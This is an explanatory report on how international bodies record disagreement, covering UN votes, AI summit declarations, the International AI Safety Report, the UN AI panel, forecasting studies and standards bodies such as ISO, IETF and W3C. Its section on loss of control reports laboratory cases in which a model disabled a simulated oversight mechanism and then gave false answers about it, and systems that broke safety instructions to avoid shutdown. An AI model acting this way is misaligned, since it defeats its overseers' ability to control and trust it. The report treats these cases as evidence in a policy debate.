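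The rule on entry into force mattered too. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any fifty states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly also adopted by vote, is still not in force because it needs ratification by all 44 states named in the treaty.

The subjects also differed greatly. A government can accept limits on whom it sells rifles to much more easily than it can give up its nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers might all have rejected a ban even if they had taken part in the negotiations. Governments that want to move the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly therefore have precedents for both success and disappointment.

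### A scientific report without its summary

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published its *Global Environment Outlook* every few years since 1997. Scientists write the report, and governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line, as they do for IPCC reports. In late October 2025, governments met in Nairobi for five days but failed to approve the summary of the seventh edition. UNEP said this was the first such failure in the series, according to *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an Agence France-Presse story published by eNCA.

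Reports differ on who objected. Agence France-Presse, which had seen the minutes, named Saudi Arabia and the United States as opponents of references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries, which it did not name, objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. A Guardian article carried by Witness Radio listed Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina.

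Robert Watson, a scientist and co-chair of the report, told BBC News that the Americans had stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference and said they could not agree with most of the report. Kapital FM quoted him as saying that "a small number of countries basically just hijacked the process". UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, also recalled that the United States had spoken only at the end, but she defended governments' right to dissent.

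The lists do not contradict each other, since several governments could have objected to different things. But readers have to reconstruct the dispute from news stories. After the agriculture assessment of 2008, anyone could look up which three governments had not fully approved the summary, even if their reasons were thin. A similar annex might have allowed the summary in Nairobi to go ahead, but only if the objectors had been willing to let the others approve it.

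UNEP published the full report on 9 December 2025. According to its web page *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, 287 experts from 82 countries contributed. UNEP replaced the summary for policymakers with an "executive summary", which did not need government approval. This executive summary, part of UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025), includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect those of UNEP.

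The authors could now keep language that governments had disputed. Their executive summary calls for phasing out and repurposing harmful subsidies worth about $1.5 trillion a year. It also predicts that the world will warm by 2.4°C to 3.9°C this century, depending on whether and how governments carry out their current policies and pledges. A summary approved by Saudi Arabia and the United States would almost certainly have been milder, but a minister could have quoted it to either government as something it had accepted.

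The UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, was meeting in Nairobi when the report came out. Some delegations refused to have the report mentioned in a decision, arguing that governments had not approved its summary, and the others eventually agreed to omit the mention. But the ministers welcomed the report's launch in their declaration, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Iran maintained a reservation about the report, and the United States dissociated itself from the declaration and everything else the Assembly had adopted. Switzerland, speaking for 58 states, regretted the challenges to the report and its summary and called for science free from political interference.

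The objectors first blocked the summary and then cited its absence as a reason to ignore the report. Scientists who publish on their own authority don't need a summary approved, but objectors can still stop a body that works by consensus from mentioning their work. It is unclear how much this matters, because the agriculture assessment had an approved summary and still changed little.

### The vote on the UN's AI panel

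Two months later the United States opposed the UN's new scientific panel on AI, this time in a body that could outvote it. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate or competence, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, answered such criticism by pointing to an independent review of more than 2,600 candidates by three UN bodies.

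Less than six months earlier, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Nobody asked for a vote, and the EU welcomed the consensus. The United States was willing to stand alone that day. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

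The United States may have hardened its position in between, or the choice of members may have turned its dislike of the panel into open opposition. Either way, it would have been a mistake to read its silence in August as support. Lovelace's main objection was to the UN's role in AI governance, which applied equally to the resolution and the list of names.

The vote was also a crude record of what governments thought. They had to vote on all forty members together, and Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of them, a Russian expert on AI regulation. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought Ukraine had doubts about the panel itself. The majority still got its panel, which included two American scientists and reported to the Geneva dialogue in July.

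### Signatures at the AI summits

Most international texts on AI come from summits, where nobody votes. The host government circulates a declaration, usually after weeks of negotiation, and publishes a list of endorsers. A government cannot block the declaration, but it can decline to endorse it without explaining why.

| Declaration | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
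| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, on military AI, February 2026 | 35 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, which called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain seems to have wanted a more demanding text and the United States a less demanding one, but the list of signatories shows only that neither signed.

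The summit in A Coruña, Spain, was the third in a series on the military use of AI. Its declaration affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged governments to test such systems and assess their risks. Although the declaration was not binding, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. About sixty countries had endorsed each of the texts from the earlier summits, in The Hague and Seoul. The United States had supported both, while China had supported only the one from The Hague.

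Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe that winter, which would mean that some of the missing signatures had little to do with AI.

Later that month, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including all three governments in the table. It dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI and proposed only voluntary projects. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement was consistent with that position because signing the declaration did not involve accepting global governance.

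Within about three weeks in February 2026, the United States refused to sign one text on AI, voted against a UN decision on AI and signed another text. Its policy hardly changed in that time, but the texts differed in how much the United States would be agreeing to and whether the UN was in charge. A host can get more signatories by asking for less, which may be why New Delhi attracted more than twice as many as A Coruña. The two summits had different subjects and guests, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

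A list of signatories also contains less information than a vote. When the Assembly appointed the AI panel, 117 of its 193 members voted yes, 2 voted no, 2 abstained and 72 did not vote. If the same 117 had signed a declaration instead, the public would have seen only that 76 states had not signed. It could not have distinguished the 2 that opposed the panel from the 74 that abstained or did not vote.

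For the same reason, the fifty countries that did not sign in A Coruña do not necessarily oppose human responsibility for weapons. Some may have refused, while others may have lacked instructions from their capitals or intended to sign later. Finding out requires asking each government, or waiting until the same principles come up in a body where it has to vote.

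## How scientific reports on AI risk treat disagreement

Scientists who do not need governments' approval can describe disagreements that governments might have asked them to leave out. Two international groups now write reports on AI without needing this approval. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley summit. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members the General Assembly appointed by vote in February 2026. Both are supposed to report where experts disagree. The safety report has done this more fully, at least on whether people could lose control of AI.

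### Who decides what goes into the International AI Safety Report

Britain, which hosted the summit, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. It also provided a secretariat, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first full edition. An interim version had come out in May 2024, and a second full edition came out in February 2026.

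In that second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that a team of more than thirty people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to a group of senior academics, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel that governments and international organisations nominate. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make many of the systems it assesses. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has final responsibility.

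A government's nominee can object to a sentence in the safety report but cannot block it, whereas governments at an IPCC session can block a sentence until its wording changes. In this report's terms, the safety report is non-consensus, even though dozens of governments support it.

The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the principles and procedures that the chair and the advisory panel agreed on. The report's writers should explain "where and why" experts disagree, and describe each side fairly. This is demanding, because writers have to give the reasons for a disagreement as well as report it. Contributors should also try to reach agreement among themselves. If they cannot, the report can note dissenting views, much as the IPCC's rules allow.

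The 2024 edition of the International AI Safety Report had a section called "Differing views", which recorded the objections of one adviser, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who thought the language made humanity's outlook seem too bleak. The 2026 edition has no such section in its table of contents, though this may only mean that no adviser asked for one.

Each edition also carries a disclaimer. The 2026 version says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments that supported it. This makes it easier for people to contribute, since nobody has to defend every sentence. But readers cannot infer from a name on the list that the person agrees with the text. China nominated an adviser, for instance, but the report is not evidence of what the Chinese government thinks about a particular risk.

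### Three descriptions of the same disagreement

Loss of control is a good test of the rule because experts' views range from considering it implausible to considering it likely. The term refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The table shows how each edition describes expert opinion on it.

| Edition | Opinions on the likelihood of loss of control | Assessment of AI systems at the time |
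|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it unlikely but severe enough to consider | They posed no significant risk of this kind |
| January 2025 | Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity | They lacked the necessary capabilities |
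| February 2026 | Some thought it implausible, and others thought it likely enough to merit attention because of its severity | They showed early signs of the capabilities, but not enough to cause loss of control |

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) attributed disagreements about this and other future risks to experts' different expectations of how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks and how well those measures would work.

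In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the middle group's estimate had changed from low to "modest". Experts may have become more worried, or the writers may have consulted different experts or preferred another word. Readers cannot tell which, because the summaries do not include the number of experts in each group or the probabilities they had in mind.

The 2026 report no longer describes the experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group. This doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the writers also narrowed the definition to cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible" and set aside scenarios in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI without any system resisting them. An expert could think loss of control likely under the old definition and unlikely under the new one.

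The 2026 edition explains the disagreement better. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. They report that some sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite publications for each view, so a reader can look up who holds it.

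The reasons behind a disagreement matter for policy. A government that thinks AI will never be capable enough to escape human control has little reason to pay for safeguards, but one that is relying on monitoring to prevent this has a strong reason to make sure companies do it. The second government could support a treaty requiring inspections alongside governments that are much more worried. Reporting only that "experts disagree" would hide this possible agreement.

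The report also describes evidence for and against the risk of losing control of AI. In one laboratory study, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done. However, models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. All this evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI agents have improved a good deal since then. According to the report, there was too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into a real loss of control.

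Other researchers have used the description to help identify what to study next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research topics, quotes the 2025 passage, including all three groups. It then proposes research on how capable AI systems are of undermining human control and how often they try. These researchers wanted to do that research, however, and a government looking for a reason to avoid regulation might have quoted only the sceptics.

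### Which governments took part in 2026

The advisory panel for the 2024 interim edition had members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The American member, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries for the 2026 edition, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States is the only country from the 2024 panel missing from the list, which still includes China, India, Britain, France and Japan.

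The word "including" introduces the list, so it might not be complete. But the 29 countries and three organisations make 32, which fits the stated total of "over 30", so an accidental omission is unlikely. People from American companies and universities still took part as reviewers, writers and senior advisers.

The edition gives no reason for the absence, which is as hard to interpret as a missing signature on a summit declaration. The American government voted against the members of the UN panel that same month, but the panel is a different body.

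The writers did not need American consent, so the United States' absence did not change what they could publish. It may affect who pays attention to the report, though. The US government can now treat it as other countries' work, and most of the companies that develop the most advanced AI are in the United States.

### The UN panel and its broad consensus

The General Assembly created the UN panel to give all governments a common scientific basis for discussing AI. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must not take instructions from any government. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and include computer scientists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. They are allowed to assess evidence but not to recommend policies, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

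The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was the panel's first report, published on 1 July, a few days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In it, the members describe their mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". "Consensus" here means wide agreement among researchers, not the diplomatic procedure.

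The two groups overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members had written for or advised the safety report. The panel also cites the 2026 safety report several times. The panel's members therefore almost certainly knew that experts disagree about loss of control.

The members had full discretion over the text, and no government had to approve it. They describe the result as "a broad consensus" and say that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They do not explain how many members had to agree before including a sentence, or how they handled objections.

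Ressa gave a rather different account in Geneva. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening session, records her telling governments that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on". She said the members had built "toward the center" and demanded the most evidence for the most contested findings.

Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if all forty members agreed on every finding, each could have endorsed every point. If they reached only broad agreement, some members must have opposed particular sentences, and a reader needs to know which ones. The difference could matter in a negotiation, because a government that dislikes a finding can ask whether all the scientists supported it, and nobody outside the panel can answer from the text.

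### Where the panel reported disagreement

The report has nearly forty pages of findings, in which the panel describes disagreements or conflicting results on three subjects.

| Subject | What the panel reported | Does it give reasons? | Does it identify the two sides? | Does it mark the strength of the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output | Yes, different assumptions about AI's abilities, how fast firms adopt it and what new work it creates | Partly, through citations and a footnote naming Goldman Sachs | Yes, in words: it lists the subject among the gaps in the evidence |
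| Jobs | Employment fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms for young American workers in exposed occupations, but Danish data show almost no effect | Yes, different institutions in the two countries | No, but it cites both studies | Yes, in words: it calls the evidence early and mixed |
| Elections | Some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections, and others contest this | Hardly, beyond noting that each case is complicated | No | No |

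The passage on economic growth is the best of the three. The panel sets out a cautious forecast, a middle one and an extreme one, and explains why they differ. It also mentions a large survey of economists and other forecasters, in which most of the experts' disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance.

Because the report printed an explanation for the economists' disagreement, readers can notice that Bengio gave a different one when he presented it. He told journalists that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go", according to the UN transcript of the press conference. If Bengio is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities should bring economists closer together. But they would still disagree if the survey is right, and governments would learn more by studying how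 firms and workers respond.

The panel's explanation for the job figures is less convincing. The panel treats the difference between the United States and Denmark as evidence that national institutions shape the effects of AI. But the American figure is for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while the panel describes the Danish data in much more general terms, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

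In one chapter of the United Nations report, the panel refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes" without mentioning that some experts contest that kind of description. The panel acknowledges this disagreement in a text box fifteen pages later, so a minister who reads only the earlier chapter would think experts agreed.

The panel also lists seven gaps in the evidence, including how far AI would help a terrorist group create a pandemic and whether existing rules on AI work. Nobody has enough evidence to answer these questions confidently, whereas experts who disagree have looked at the same evidence and reached different conclusions. Governments can respond to a gap by paying for research, but more research may not settle a disagreement.

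The panel writes that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It cites laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel does not present loss of control as a disagreement or a gap, and does not mention that some experts consider it implausible.

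A sceptic could accept much of this. A risk can grow significantly and still be small, and the lack of a reliable method of control does not show that disaster is likely. But governments also want to know how large the risk is. Experts disagree most about that, as the safety report had told governments five months earlier.

The panel's forecast of AI progress has a similar weakness. It describes AI as advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", with one set of developments each for the short, medium and long term. Bengio described the disagreement better at the press conference, where he set out several possible futures. He said some researchers thought AI had reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for that. Others expected the current trend to continue, and many feared an acceleration as AI did more of the research. Some people at AI companies thought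 this might be eighteen months to two years away, while Bengio called himself agnostic.

Finally, unlike the IPCC, the panel has no common scale for the strength of evidence. It sometimes uses words such as "early" and "thin", but readers cannot compare its confidence across findings.

### Did the panel smooth over its differences?

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it on these grounds. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that a body mandated to document disagreement had produced a "smoothed broad consensus". They were not hostile to the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

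They thought that forty experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that the value of an independent panel lies in showing governments where its experts disagree. They wanted the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its method for handling minority opinions. When members disagree, they wanted it to present the competing views with the basis for each, and to use consistent language for the strength of the evidence. They also asked for summaries of its meetings.

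Tucker and colleagues connected this with a second complaint, that the panel had given prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk. They thought this reflected the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They argued that a reader could not tell whether the panel had weighed these risks against others or had simply chosen members who cared about them, though they did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

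This second complaint is only partly fair, because the panel also wrote at length about children, neglected languages and the concentration of economic power. But the complaint shows why leaving out the sceptics was unwise. If the panel had reported that some experts doubt the risk of losing control, and explained why it still thought the risk deserved attention, critics would have found it harder to attribute the emphasis to the panel's membership.

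The panel's short timetable is a good excuse. It first met in March and had to report before the Geneva meeting in July. Ressa told journalists that the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the text in about a month and a half. They met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online. Negotiating a fair description of each side of a dispute takes longer than agreeing on a cautious sentence. The panel called the report preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

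A stronger defence is that governments might misuse a record of dissent. The panel could have written that most members considered loss of control a serious risk but a few considered it implausible. A government opposed to regulation could then have quoted only the second half and attributed it to the UN's own scientists. That quotation would carry more weight than one from an individual researcher.

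Naming the dissenters could make this worse. If the only member who objected to a finding came from Russia or the United States, many readers would assume that the objection was political, even if it was sound. The member might also come under pressure at home for objecting or for staying silent.

At the press conference, Bengio gave a related reason for caution, arguing that people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences. His example was the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. His argument is a good one for keeping governments out of the drafting and for not recommending policies, but it does not justify leaving out disagreements among scientists, which are part of the evidence governments need.

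The other arguments also have limits. The panel could have described the opposing views without naming anyone, as the safety report does. A government that wants to quote sceptics can already find them elsewhere, including in the safety report. The panel was too short of time to write a long account of the dispute over loss of control, but it could still have included a short one by citing the two-sentence description its co-chair had already published.

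Ressa's principle of demanding more evidence for contested findings makes the findings that remain harder to attack, which is useful for a new body with a powerful opponent. But it has another drawback, because it removes opinions at both ends of the range. Governments don't learn how many experts consider a catastrophe implausible or how many consider it likely, and they may mistake the centre for the whole range. Policymakers ran the same risk with the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level.

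Tucker and colleagues are right on loss of control and the pace of progress, but on economics the panel did roughly what they asked for. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, so it could improve before 2027.

### Asking what would change people's minds

Even when a report describes both sides well, governments still have to decide what to do about the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, tried a method called adversarial collaboration. People who disagree work together to find out why, and agree on evidence that would help settle the matter.

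The institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Half were experts who were concerned about AI, and half were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They read each other's arguments, discussed them online and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse by 2100. The typical estimate was 20 percent among the concerned experts and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

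Both groups then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The questions had to have an answer by 2030, so that people could check them. A simple example shows how to measure the importance of a crux. Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. She thinks there is a one in four chance that a certain dangerous ability will appear in AI by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 25 percent, and if it does not, she will lower it to 5 percent. The average size of the change is

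$$0.25 \times 15 + 0.75 \times 5 = 7.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A question whose answer would change her estimate by 7.5 points on average is an important crux for her. If the answer would also change a sceptic's estimate and bring the two closer, the question is a good one for a negotiating body to watch.

One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups. The discussions hardly moved either side. The institute concluded that the two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years and differed mainly in their longer-term expectations and their general view of how the world works.

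That result suggests that a few more years of evidence may not bring experts together. The study did find more agreement on the broader question of how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The two groups therefore disagreed less about whether AI could eventually do great harm than about how soon and how completely it might do so.

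The numbers come from only 22 participants, so they may not represent experts in general. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which makes the gap between them larger than it would be in a random sample.

Later events have tested some of the sceptics' short-term expectations. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022, in which many superforecasters took part. They had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on AI and other risks had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but they were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. The wrong forecast about mathematics is a reason to give the sceptics' views on the speed of AI progress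 less weight, though it does not show that they are wrong about extinction.

The institute has since set up a panel of more than three hundred experts who regularly make new forecasts. These will show whether opinions change as evidence arrives, but unlike the 2023 study, the panel does not have opponents work together.

In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues already used the institute's forecasts to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. Either group of scientists could also print two or three cruxes beside each major disagreement. On loss of control, for instance, they could report which results would worry the sceptics and which would reassure the others. Governments could then agree to meet again if an evaluator reported one of those results, even if they still disagreed about the risk.

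Such an exercise takes time and needs participants who will state in advance what would prove them wrong. The 2023 study took longer than the UN panel had for its preliminary report, but the panel has until 2027 to write the next one.

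## How standards bodies proceed over objections

Scientists writing a report on AI can describe two opposing views without choosing between them, but engineers writing a technical standard usually have to choose, because two programs cannot exchange data if each expects a different format. Standards bodies have therefore developed procedures for hearing an objection, answering it and publishing the standard anyway. Members tolerate this partly because most standards are voluntary, so a company that loses the argument can keep using something else. They have more to lose when a law refers to the standard, as trade law does with food standards and the EU's AI Act does with standards for AI.

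### Sustained opposition in ISO and IEC

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. Their joint procedures define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). This is easier to reach than consensus among states, which a single formal objection can prevent. To prevent consensus at ISO or IEC, an objection must be about something substantial, and an important part of the affected interests must maintain it in minuted meetings.

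The leaders of the committee writing the standard judge whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does not, they note it in the minutes and carry on. If it does, they have to try in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead even if they fail, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

The draft then goes through one or two ballots. In the first, called the enquiry, national bodies have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. A country that votes against must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.

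Suppose 30 participating countries vote for a draft standard on AI and 12 vote against. The draft fails, because 12 of 42 votes is 29 percent. Now suppose three of the 12 object only that the standard would encourage an immoral use of AI. The committee's secretary would ask them for technical comments, and a management board would consider the matter if they could not agree. If the three votes were not counted, the draft would pass, with 9 of 39 votes against, or 23 percent.

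After the enquiry, the secretariat circulates all comments with its own observations, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the committee makes technical changes, the new draft normally goes to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds. Nobody can change the substance of the text after that. The committee marks any further comments "noted for future consideration" and keeps them for the next edition.

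A national body that still objects can appeal within eight weeks, first to the management board and then to the organisation's governing board. It can appeal against a draft only if the draft raises a question of principle or might damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot.

A committee that cannot settle its technical disputes in time can instead publish a less authoritative document called a Technical Specification. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different solutions, so engineers can sometimes publish both sides of a dispute and let users choose. Treaty negotiators mostly cannot do this with the two versions of a bracketed paragraph.

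The public sees little of this process because ISO and IEC keep journalists out of meetings and forbid participants from commenting publicly on the positions others took there.

### Rough consensus in the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate online. It has no formal members, so it could not easily decide who could vote. It uses *rough consensus* instead, which means a working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it.

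In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it will draw endless complaints. In one of his examples, an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y is more elegant. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested protocol is too risky. The chair can then declare rough consensus for X. The objector is owed a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

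The number of people on each side does not determine whether there is rough consensus. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, which lets them gauge opinion without counting. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might amount to rough consensus, while a hundred in favour and five against might not. The hundred cannot simply outvote the five if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered.

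He also rejects two common diplomatic practices. One is trading objections, as China did over peaceful nuclear explosions in the test ban talks. He thinks such a trade leaves both sides' objections unanswered. The other is treating silence as consent. If an engineer gives up from exhaustion, the objection remains open and the group should still answer it.

The method's weakness is that it depends heavily on the chair's judgement. The chair has to understand the technology well enough to tell whether the group has really considered an objection. Resnick wrote partly because many IETF decisions had come to look like votes.

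### The encrypted media vote of 2017

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. Its members are companies, universities, charities and other organisations, and any of them can file a *formal objection* to a decision. In 2017, objections that staff could not resolve went to the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee. Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C manager, explained that the director had to publish the substance of the dissent and answer it at least 14 days before the standard came out.

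That year's dispute was over Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play encrypted films by connecting to separate decryption software. Netflix and other media companies wanted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to the consortium, objected because laws in the United States and elsewhere forbid people to bypass such encryption even for otherwise lawful purposes. It offered to drop its opposition if the members signed a covenant not to use these laws against anyone unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement.

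In its later appeal, EFF (2017) gave three reasons for the covenant. Security researchers needed to look for flaws in the decryption software without fear of being sued. People with disabilities needed programs that had to bypass the encryption, for instance to scan films for flashing lights that might cause seizures. And new companies could get a licence for the decryption software only by promising not to do lawful things that established companies disliked.

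According to EFF, dozens of members opposed publishing the standard without such protections, including the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and the browser company Brave. Another member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed a much narrower covenant that would protect only researchers who revealed leaks of private data, but Netflix's representative dismissed that too.

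On 6 July 2017 W3C announced that Berners-Lee had decided to publish Encrypted Media Extensions. Its *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) lists seven objections and answers each one.

| Objection | Director's answer | Change to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Users lack protection | The standard covered this, but in scattered places | Editors gathered the requirements together |
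| Free software projects would struggle to support it | They can implement it, and nobody has to | None |
| It does not define the decryption software | Overruled for the first version | None, but open for later versions |
| There is no covenant | Overruled, because members had not agreed on one | None |
| It makes films harder to adapt for people with disabilities | It works better than earlier methods | Editors clarified the text on captions and similar aids |
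| New companies would struggle to compete | New browsers had managed to support it | None |
| Archives could not preserve encrypted films | Out of scope, so overruled | None |

The objectors got clearer wording on two points but no new protection. Berners-Lee was "in total agreement" with the concern about archives but considered it a problem with copyright law. He had supported the idea of the covenant, but thought that a minority of members should not block work that the consortium had approved at the start without any mention of one.

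EFF appealed, arguing that nobody had ever asked the members about a covenant. According to Mercier (2017), more than 5 percent of members requested a vote on the appeal, enough to require one. EFF wanted them to vote on whether to negotiate a covenant before publication, but they voted instead on whether to approve or reject the decision to publish. W3C (2017) reported that 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned, complaining in its letter that the director had personally overridden every objection.

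Of the 165 members that took a side, 65.5 percent were in favour and 34.5 percent were against. The standard would have failed under the ISO and IEC thresholds, because support was slightly too low and opposition was clearly too high. Those thresholds are for national bodies, not companies and charities, but the comparison shows how much the outcome can depend on what a standards body counts as agreement.

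The consortium's best argument was that browsers had already adopted the technology, so refusing to publish the standard would not have got rid of encrypted films. It also pointed out that implementing the standard was voluntary, but that did not help the researchers EFF was worried about, because the laws on bypassing encryption applied to them whether or not they had agreed to the standard. The consortium recommended that companies not use these laws against security and privacy research, whereas a covenant would have bound them not to.

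A council has since taken over the director's job of ruling on objections. In the ten completed cases that W3C lists, the council overruled the objectors five times and upheld an objection once. It unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation in three cases and delegated one to the chief executive. In August 2025 the consortium added a formal stage for settling problems in a group's charter before members vote on it (W3C, 2025). Such a stage might have helped in 2013, when the consortium took up encrypted media. By the vote four years later, companies had invested too much in the standard to reconsider its purpose.

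### Ractopamine and the legal force of food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, sets voluntary food standards. But World Trade Organization (WTO) law presumes that a national food safety rule is legitimate if it conforms to a Codex standard. A government that wants a stricter rule has to justify it scientifically if another WTO member brings a case.

This made the commission's decision on ractopamine important. Farmers in some countries feed the drug to pigs and cattle to make them grow faster and leaner. The EU bans using drugs this way and refuses imports of meat from treated animals. In July 2012 the commission voted 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to allow residues of up to 10 micrograms per kilogram in meat, and more in liver and kidney (FAO, 2012). Opponents had their reservations recorded.

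A recorded reservation in Codex does not have the effect of a treaty reservation, so the EU could not use it to prevent the standard from counting against it in a trade dispute. In a 1997 case about beef hormones, a WTO panel had already decided that it made no difference whether Codex had adopted a standard by consensus or by a narrow majority. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that the vote made the WTO much more likely to rule against a country with a stricter policy.

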